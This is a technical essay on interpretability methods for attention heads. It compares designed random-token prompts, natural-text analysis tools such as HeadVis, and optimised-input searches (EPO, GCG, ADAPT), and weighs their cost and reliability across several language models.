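The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction scores together cover only a small part of the attention pattern. For a prompt made of a start token and two copies of a 50-token block, they cover 200 of the pattern's 5,151 usable entries, just under 4%.

Heads that attend to something no score covers are easy to detect, because the model computes the whole attention pattern anyway. A researcher can add up a head's attention to the induction, previous-token and duplicate-token targets, the start token and the current token, then check how much is left. A large remainder means the head attends to something else. Researchers can also measure each head's effect on the model's answer, which doesn't require specifying a position. The sycophancy study found its opinion heads this way.

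Structure missing from the prompt is a harder problem. A block of random tokens has order, distance and repetition, but no grammar, rhyme or translation. A head that needs one of these will probably attend to the start token throughout, leaving no other attention to investigate. Some structure gets in by accident, such as a repeated name or the two halves of a long word in the right order, but too rarely to have much effect on an average.

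### A duplicate-token head that fails the test

Head 0.10 of GPT-2 small attends from the second "John" to the first in the name task, but it did not stand out on repeated random tokens, so Wang and colleagues examined its behavior on ordinary web text. There it attends strongly to the current token, unless the token is a repeated name, in which case it attends to the earlier occurrence. It finds duplicates only at short range.

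The random-token test is therefore less likely to detect this head, because few of the tokens in the block are names and, with blocks of 100 tokens, every duplicate is 100 positions back. Repeating a list of names at several distances would show which of these factors matters more.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the head contributes to the name task. They removed all three of their duplicate-token heads from the circuit, then restored each one alone. The table shows how far the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong name's, next to the duplicate-token scores Yamagiwa and colleagues measured on random tokens.

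| Head restored | Duplicate-token score | Lead of the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 1.90 |
| 0.10 | at most 0.023 | 1.66 |
| 3.0 | 0.660 | 1.05 |

Head 3.0 has by far the highest score of the three, but restoring it helps least. Restoring head 0.10 helps more than twice as much, although that head isn't in the top ten for duplicate tokens. These effects come from a model in which Wang and colleagues had replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, so they may differ in the intact model, but head 0.10 clearly contributes.

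### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word at once, even when the tokeniser splits it into several tokens. They call these concept induction heads. The test adds a multi-token word or name to the repeated random block. For "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", it works as follows:

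1. Write a block of random tokens followed by "waxwing".
2. After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
3. Make a second version of the prompt with unrelated tokens in the first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
4. Take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt, and insert it at the same position in the second.
5. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" one position later.

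The model computes the head's output before it reaches the second "w", so a head that copies one token at a time should promote "w". If "ax" also becomes more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms. The token-copying score instead uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the increase for the next token.

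Neither score depends on where the head attends. Feucht and colleagues checked attention separately and found that token-copying heads tend to attend to the next token, here "w", as the standard definition requires, while concept-copying heads tend to attend to the end of the word, "wing". The usual induction score counts only attention to "w", so it misses most of what concept-copying heads do. Among the top concept-copying heads of Llama-2-7B, this score reached only about 0.20. A cut-off of 0.3 would exclude them all, even though the measurement gave less weight to attention on tokens with small value vectors, such as the start token.

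The concept-copying scores are very small. Head 14.1, the strongest in Llama-2-7B, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. As a control, Feucht and colleagues measured the same effect for the second of several random tokens. The largest increases were at most a third as large as those for real words, which suggests that the heads copy words rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

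Ablation provides stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and then a second list, such as the translations of those words, with the last item missing. They ranked the heads by each score and replaced the outputs of the top ones with their averages. This is what happened in Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept-copying heads ablated | Token-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
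| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |
| Copying random tokens | little effect | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The model can copy English words by meaning or token by token, so it can still copy them when the heads for either method are removed. With its top 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been given to copy, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing the token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B.

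Token-copying and concept-copying heads overlap only a little. Across all the heads in a model, token-copying and concept-copying scores were negatively correlated in three of the four models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. But each model has a few heads that seem to copy both tokens and concepts. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B has the third-highest token-copying score and also attends to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so a random-token test might have found them then but missed them later.

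Some heads that translate, such as the one Olsson and colleagues describe, pass the standard test. A survey on random tokens can therefore find some heads that work with meaning and miss others, without showing how many it missed.

### Rhymes, years and line breaks

Examining where a head attends in ordinary text can reveal functions that nobody thought to test. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts, starting with the examples where its attention is strongest. The researchers used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model.

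One head matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues traced this to features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable properties. At "gleam", the query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in this matching. Both promote the token they attend to, in this case a line break, so a copying score wouldn't distinguish them.

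Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. They call all of these "fuzzy" induction.

The rhyme head also performs ordinary induction, for example when "I'm" occurs twice, which makes sense because a repeated word sounds the same both times. A repeated block of random tokens might well detect this head, but researchers would then record it as a literal copier and miss its response to rhymes.

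Another head, in an early layer, has three unrelated behaviours. Earlier research had studied it for its part in working out the width of a line of text. HeadVis showed two more:

| Behaviour | Example | Most similar standard type |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | from a line break to an earlier one | duplicate-token |
| Years | from "776" to "1" in 1776 | previous-token |
| Long words | from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" | previous-token |

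Each behaviour resembles a standard type but applies to only a few tokens. Random blocks rarely contain "1" followed by "776", or the pieces of a long word in order, and they contain at most one or two line breaks among many tokens. The head would therefore probably score low for both types. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are separate, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each form three distinct clusters.

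### Scoring heads on natural text

HeadVis also includes an induction score, the usual average attention to induction targets. Luger and colleagues calculate it on a standard text dataset instead of random blocks, so it covers literal repeats that occur naturally.

The score helped Luger and colleagues find induction heads at all depths of the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend towards fuzzier matching. But the researchers point out that the score does not track fuzzy induction, because it counts a match only if the tokens are identical. "Gleam" and "dream" are different tokens, so linking them does not raise the rhyme head's score.

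Natural text also contains the coincidences that random tokens remove, so it helps to score each head on both. A head that scores well on natural text but poorly on random tokens may need meaningful context, or it may only be attending to plausible next words.

These comparisons are now much easier to make. Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, includes induction and previous-token scores for each head. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

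*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) scored 192 heads in Google's Gemma 4 31B on 95 English sentences, using eight measures, including attention to the previous token, to induction targets and to other forms of the current word. The study counted a head as having a single function if a score was more than 1.5 times the average for the layers it examined. Only 38 heads, about 20%, met this fairly loose condition, leaving the other 154 without a label. Because the cut-off is relative, it doesn't show how much attention the 38 heads give to their targets.

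A larger survey shows how much attention falls outside the three standard functions. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, including the start token and line breaks. The rest was distributed as follows:

| Position attended to | Share of non-sink attention |
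|---|---|
| Previous token | 8.1% |
| Earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| Token after the last earlier occurrence | 1.7% |
| Current token and others up to 64 back | 44.4% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Other | 8.5% |

Only about 11% of this attention went to the positions tested by the repeated random block, partly because novels repeat themselves much less than the block does. A small share of attention can still matter a lot when a repeat occurs, but the three scores leave most of the attention in ordinary reading unexplained.

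The heads also didn't fit neatly into single categories. Oskin sorted attention into 12 operations, and the median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention. A category such as "content words 65 or more tokens back" describes where a head attends but not why, so counting attention on natural text doesn't by itself identify a head's function.

### Choosing between several earlier matches

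A block repeated once also can't show how a head distributes its attention among several earlier matches, because each token in the second copy has only one. In the Shakespeare experiment in *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025), head 1 in layer 15 attended most to the most recent of the seven repetitions, head 6 attended most to the first, and head 4 attended about equally to all seven.

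Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the order of the tokens in the third repetition, so that it no longer helped predict the rest. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. On a standard two-copy prompt, all these heads could get similar scores.

Oskin found that the choice of which earlier occurrence to use matters in novels as well. The study identified 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, and used whatever followed that occurrence to predict the next token. This worked better than using the most recent occurrence or the one with the most common continuation.

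### Do low-scoring heads do anything?

Oskin's survey suggests that most heads are active much of the time. A head counted as resting at a position if at least 90% of its attention went to sinks. Half of Mistral-7B's heads rested at fewer than 4% of positions, and only a quarter rested at more than about 23%. This evidence is indirect, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the model's predictions.

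Variengien gives more direct evidence in a reply to a comment on *Some common confusion about induction heads*. A group of researchers measured how much each head in GPT-2 small relies on distant context by replacing that context with unrelated text, only in the input to that head, and checking how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads relied heavily on distant context but had low induction scores.

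Variengien did not know what those heads do. They might perform a kind of induction that appears only in natural text, or something else. The reply doesn't identify the heads or give any numbers, so it is evidence that such heads exist but not that they are common. The method uses ordinary text and doesn't specify a target position, so it avoids both weaknesses of the designed prompt. However, it shows only that a head uses distant context, not what the head uses that context for.

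### Turning a new hypothesis into a new prompt

Researchers can also design prompts other than the standard block. Once they suspect a new function, they can build a prompt for it, as Feucht and colleagues did by adding one word to the random tokens. To test the rhyme head, they could end lines with different words that rhyme and compare the results with those for words that don't.

Designed prompts can also reveal things that natural text doesn't. The tokeniser in Claude Haiku 3.5 splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head with three behaviours seemed to respond to all of them. But when Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had shown this limit. Controlled sentences also helped them explain part of the behaviour of a head that responds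 to place names.

Even if this reply is right, the hypothesis has to come from something other than a score on a repeated random block, as it did in three studies. Feucht and colleagues drew on earlier evidence that models store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, and on a psychological theory that people can read either by whole words or by letters and sounds. Wang and colleagues found head 0.10 by tracing a task, and Luger and colleagues found the rhyme head by looking through text.

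Language models can now also suggest hypotheses about what a head does. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of a head's attention on short children's stories and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention pattern, where 100% is a perfect match. The best program for each head of GPT-2 small overlapped by 69% on average according to the main text, or 61% according to the appendix.

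High overlap doesn't always mean that a program has found the head's function. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to something unknown, a program that predicts attention only to the first token would score 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, while missing the more interesting 10%. This matters because programs that attend mainly to the first token were the best match for many heads in GPT-2 small.

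The search also relied partly on suspected functions. The language model had instructions to look for positional and grammatical patterns, and simple children's stories contain little that would activate a head specialised in computer code or translation. For 95.8% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head, so the programs are more useful as hypotheses to test than as explanations of individual heads.

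Some functions may also be too hard to describe precisely enough to build a prompt for. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for selecting the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to write, including in sentiment classification and dialogue. They think this may be a single general function, but they can't describe it precisely enough to check. Without such a description, nobody can build a prompt and predict where the head should attend in it.

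## How do designed prompts compare with inputs optimised to excite a head?

Instead of designing a prompt themselves, researchers can run a search that changes a prompt's tokens to make a chosen quantity inside the model as large as possible. This technique, activation maximisation, doesn't require a prediction about where a head should attend, so it could in principle reveal functions that nobody has thought to test. Researchers have used it mostly on image models and, more recently, on neurons and features in language models. No published study seems to optimise text for whole attention heads, so the case for using it on them rests on results for other targets.

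### How a search builds a prompt

The best-known method for text comes from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, who tested it on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Choose a number f that the model computes from the prompt, such as the activation of one neuron.
2. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens each.
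3. Use gradients to estimate how f would change if a different token stood at each position, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for every position.
4. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a token on the shortlist.
5. Run the model on all 256 candidates and measure f directly.
6. Keep the best candidates and return to step 3, for 300 rounds in total.

For step 3, the algorithm represents each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's slot and 0s elsewhere. The model's output depends smoothly on these numbers, so one backward pass gives a gradient g(p, b) for every token b at every position p. Replacing token a with token b at position p should change f by roughly g(p, b) − g(p, a).

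A search that maximises only f usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural text:

objective = f(prompt) − λ × (the model's average loss on the tokens of the prompt)

A larger λ gives more readable prompts with weaker activations. The right balance varies by target, so EPO uses eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best prompt for each. With a single prompt and no penalty, EPO is the same as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that make chat models produce objectionable content.

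One of the targets was neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". Such strings are so rare that a researcher reading ordinary text would probably never come across them.

### Why tokens are harder than pixels

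A search can adjust every pixel of an image slightly in the direction of the gradient, but it can't adjust text this way because tokens are discrete. Some earlier attempts let the vectors that represent tokens vary freely and then replaced each one with the nearest real token. Thompson and colleagues note that this replacement can leave the activation low.

A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change, while swapping a token is a large change. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked in *ADAPT* how well gradients predict good swaps for features of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients at each position. The swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from all ranks among those tokens, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. Other useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, had very poor gradients.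 A gradient search might therefore do badly on heads that depend on line breaks, such as the rhyme head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

For induction heads, the search's success depends heavily on which token swaps the gradient shortlists. Suppose a search tries to make an ideal induction head attend from the last of 12 tokens to a chosen earlier position. The last token must then match the token just before that position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 600,000 possible single-token swaps, and only two of them create the match. A search that chose swaps at random would find one of the two in fewer than a quarter of runs, even with 76,800 candidates per run. If the gradient always put both on the shortlist, a search testing 256 candidates per round would find one about once every 12 rounds.

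Some improvements require two token swaps at once, and neither swap helps alone. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, changing just one may make the text less natural without raising the activation, so the search gets stuck. To counter this, EPO discards all but one of its prompts every 30 rounds and builds a new set from the one it kept.

Later methods address this problem further. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) added two ways of changing many tokens at once. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second language model fills in most of the rest. Cardoso and colleagues' method, also called ADAPT, first grows several groups of prompts from text to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves each group separately, so that one early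 success doesn't displace the others. It reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of 486 features and higher activations than EPO on 79%.

The two studies disagree about which of the older methods, EPO or GCG, works better. EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in Graham and colleagues' tests, but GCG beat EPO on 63% in Cardoso and colleagues'. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Graham and colleagues counted only reasonably natural prompts, which rules out most of what GCG produces. Cardoso and colleagues scored prompts by raw activation, and also let GCG improve six prompts independently.

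### What should the search maximise in a head?

The search optimises a single number, f. A neuron has one activation at each position, so f is easy to choose. On a 12-token prompt, a head has 78 attention weights and 12 output vectors, and each obvious choice of f has trivial solutions. Luger and colleagues give similar reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons, including that a head combines two circuits and acts across a whole context.

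The simplest quantity to maximise is a single attention weight. Using the largest weight in the whole pattern doesn't work, because the first row has only one entry, which is always 1. Fixing the reading position doesn't help much if the target can be anywhere, since a head with nothing to match in the prompt will attend to the start token. Excluding the start token as a target prevents this, but the search may then find another sink, such as a full stop.

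The attention weight is also hard to optimise when it starts near zero. If a position has weight A, a small increase in its score before softmax raises the weight by about A(1 − A) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 at A = 0.5, but only about 0.001 at A = 0.001. Any penalty for unnatural text could then easily outweigh the signal from the head. Maximising the logarithm of the weight would avoid this, because the factor becomes 1 − A, which is close to 1 when the weight is small.

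A second option is to maximise the size of the head's output. This discourages attention to the start token, since a head that attends mostly there writes little. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that seem to reduce a head's output by increasing its attention to the start token. But the output is a weighted average of the vectors that the head would write for each position, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. The search can therefore succeed by finding a token with an unusually large vector. If it fills the prompt with that token, the output will be large almost wherever the head attends, and the result will not be evidence about the QK circuit.

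The search can also maximise the output along a chosen direction, such as the direction that raises the logit of "dog". For any head that copies, the trivial solution is a prompt full of "dog". Thompson and colleagues had the same problem when they maximised the model's prediction of a word, and they had to ban every variant of the word from the prompt. Graham and colleagues saw it too when the search had to rewrite one sentence of a story to make a given word a more likely continuation. In eight of the 20 stories they inspected, EPO had put the word itself into the sentence.

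The direction also has to be chosen, and choosing "dog" is already a guess about the head. Features learned from the model's own activity are less arbitrary. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) goes further and replaces whole heads with smaller units. One of them performs induction only for the token "you", and its function is split almost equally between two ordinary heads in the same layer. Such a unit writes along a single direction, so it has one activation per position and would be a much easier target for optimisation than a head. But the result would describe the unit, not either of the heads.

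Researchers could instead maximise the average attention weight on one of the diagonals used for the standard scores. This goal is clear, but it requires a hypothesis about what the head does, which the search was meant to avoid. A search on the induction diagonal can only find the tokens that make the head's attention look most like induction.

Optimising inputs could still be useful with an added constraint. Suppose the search has to maximise attention from one position to the token that follows an earlier position, but may not use any token twice. An exact-matching induction head should then score poorly on every prompt. For the rhyme head, the search might find pairs such as "dream" and "gleam", and a head that attends at a fixed distance would score well on almost any prompt. The search would then look for counterexamples to the induction label instead of more examples of it. Thompson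 and colleagues' ban on target words shows that such constraints are easy to add, but nobody seems to have tried this on heads.

The closest experiment is in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which optimised images to excite individual entries of the keys, queries and values in an image transformer. The results were mostly fine-grained, noisy patterns that the researchers could not interpret, and early and late layers looked alike. The same method gave clear images for units in the feed-forward layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the model packs too many concepts into the 768 entries of the keys, queries and values, whereas the feed-forward layer has 3,072 units to spread them over. They did not optimise for a whole attention pattern, so the experiment does not test any of the objectives above, but it suggests that inputs optimised for attention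 heads may also be hard to interpret.

### What does a search cost?

Scoring every head takes far less compute with designed prompts than with optimised inputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues' 128 repeated random blocks total about 26,000 tokens, and running the model on them once gives all three scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. An optimisation search must be repeated for each head. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, each search tests 300 × 256 = 76,800 candidates, so 144 heads require about 11 million prompts and 133 million tokens. That is roughly 5,000 times as many tokens as the designed test uses, and the search also has to compute gradients.

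The published running times, each on a single graphics processor, give an idea of what this means in hours:

| Method | Model | One run | Runs per target | 144 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO, Thompson and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 200 seconds | 1 | 8 hours |
| EPO, Graham and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 158 seconds | 3 | 19 hours |
| ADAPT | Gemma 2 2B | 80 seconds | 1 | 3 hours |

GPT-2 small is much smaller than either model, so the real times would be shorter. Searching all its heads is therefore practical if one to three runs per head are enough, but they may not be. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times to study neuron 5, which takes more than three hours at 200 seconds a run.

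A single pass through a large collection of text can record the strongest examples for every neuron or head at once. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts with the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of text, which is as many tokens as about 540 runs of EPO. One EPO run per head would therefore use fewer tokens than this scan for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but more for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B.

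### How far can the results be trusted?

Scores from designed prompts are easy to reproduce. Two groups working years apart found nearly the same leading heads in GPT-2 small. The results of a search for optimised inputs depend much more on chance. In Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs, which differed only in their random starting points, the highest activation of neuron 5 ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, and the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation in the dataset. A search may fail only because it got stuck, so a failure is weak evidence that a head has no function.

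A successful search can mislead too. Neuron 5's activations above 5 came almost exclusively from example-related phrases, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A list of only the strongest prompts would have left these out. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the search found prompts with higher activations than any example in the dataset, yet the neuron's function remained unclear. The prompts contained words such as "modules", list numbers such as "1:" and the word "depending", with no obvious connection between them.

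Every search also ends with some best prompt, even if the head does nothing in particular, so it helps to compare the result with a baseline. When Thompson and colleagues maximised random directions in the residual stream, they measured each direction on 1,024 random prompts and reported the optimised value in standard deviations above that average. The same calculation for a head would show whether its response to the optimised prompt is unusual, but not whether that response matters for the model's predictions.

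Neither approach uses realistic text. The researcher controls how a random block is unnatural, while a search selects whichever unnatural strings have the largest effect. For example, neuron 5 activated strongly on "example f.ie.", probably because the string triggers several detectors at once. The model also represents optimised prompts differently from their natural-language equivalents. *Intriguing properties of language models* reports that a simple classifier can distinguish the two using only a few of the model's internal features. But removing those features did not consistently affect optimised prompts more than natural ones, so they don't fully explain why optimised prompts work.

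Penalising unnatural text reduces the problem but makes the optimised inputs less effective. Without a limit on how unnatural the prompts could be, EPO aligned the residual stream with random directions better than the best examples in 100 million tokens of real text, but with a limit it did slightly worse. Graham and colleagues found that EPO did better on features, beating the strongest dataset example on about 95% of them even when only reasonably natural prompts counted. Random directions may be a harder target because the model is unlikely to use them.

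More natural prompts aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author, judge how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Adding a penalty to GCG made no clear difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer, and ADAPT's prompts were rated best. But the raters could see a written explanation of each feature and examples from real text, so the study shows only that the prompts often match a known pattern. Working out an unknown pattern from the prompts is harder.

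The main strength of a search is that it can find inputs researchers did not expect. In one case from Graham and colleagues, the dataset texts that activated a feature most strongly suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly. In another, the published description of a feature was misleading, and the optimised prompts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Prompts designed from either original description would have tested the wrong idea.

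### Evidence from vision

Researchers have directly compared how well optimised and natural inputs explain units in image models. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate one unit of a network. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

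| Images shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| One optimised image | 65% |
| One photograph | 73% |

The optimised images were clearly useful, but photographs were better, and participants answered faster with them. Experts did no better than other people. The experiment favoured photographs in one respect, because the new images were photographs too. Optimised images might be more useful for learning how a unit responds to unusual inputs.

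*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found the same advantage for natural images in every network it tested. One possible reason comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which found that an optimised image of a cat, for example, often activated different units from photographs of cats. The optimised image may therefore not capture the features the network uses to recognise cats.

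Optimisation methods have improved since then. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) produced images that people found easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. The study mainly compared optimised images with each other, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results.

These findings may not carry over to attention heads, because a head's function often lies in the relation between two positions, and no vision study tested anything similar. The findings are still a good reason to look at strong natural examples before running a search.

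### From real text to a designed test

Searching real text avoids the strange strings that an optimiser produces, and it doesn't require a hypothesis. But it can miss rare triggers, and it can't separate properties that always occur together in the text. Designed prompts are good at separating such properties, so the two methods complement each other.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used real text to examine every head in GPT-2 small. They split the output of each attention layer into features, found the ten most closely associated with each head, and read the texts that activated those features most strongly. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits and completes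 web addresses. They built a separate set of prompts for each task, and in both cases removing 10.2 did more damage than removing any other head in its layer.

Kissane and colleagues' study of heads 5.1 and 5.5 shows more clearly what real text can add. The two heads have almost identical induction scores on the standard repeated block, but the texts associated with 5.1 mostly contained longer repeats, where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. The researchers therefore made random prompts with a controlled number of matching tokens. With one matching token, 5.5 scored about 0.7 and 5.1 scored less than 0.3. With two or more, 5.1 rose above 0.7.

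They then took real passages with longer repeats and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. The induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The standard block couldn't reveal this difference because nearly every token in its second copy follows a long match. They had formed the hypothesis from real text and isolated the cause with random tokens, and the edited passages confirmed that it also applies to natural language.

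The same approach clarified the position signal in the name task. Features in the layers that contain the induction heads suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John". To test this, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the output of those layers into the original run. 93% of the model's preference for the correct name remained when they changed the names and added filler in two places but kept the order around "and", compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

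Hayes and colleagues offer another way to test a hypothesis suggested by examples. Their hypotheses are programs that output an attention pattern, so researchers can replace a real head with a program while the model runs and measure how much worse the model performs, which they can't do with a description in words.

Designed tests can leave much of a head's behaviour unexplained, as they did for one head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues listed the tokens most involved in its attention, and most were places, with some people and sports teams. The obvious guess, that the head links related names, doesn't fully explain its attention. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a few sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from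 "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

This suggested that the head attends to whatever does not belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. The head's attention from the country's name was strongest to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences, compared with about 20% expected from a head with no preference.

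The head's weights supported the result. Luger and colleagues measured the similarity between country queries and city keys on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged −0.47 when the city was in the country and about 0 when it was elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's weights acted on them, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign of the similarity.

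Yet when Luger and colleagues went back to real text, the rule explained only some of what they saw. Some of the strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which made sense only after they traced an earlier head. That head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, so the later head was again linking a country to something that didn't match it.

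Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the 51 other African countries, which don't match Zambia either, the median attention was 0.27. The rule correctly predicts that most of them get more attention than Zambia, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast gets so much more than the rest.
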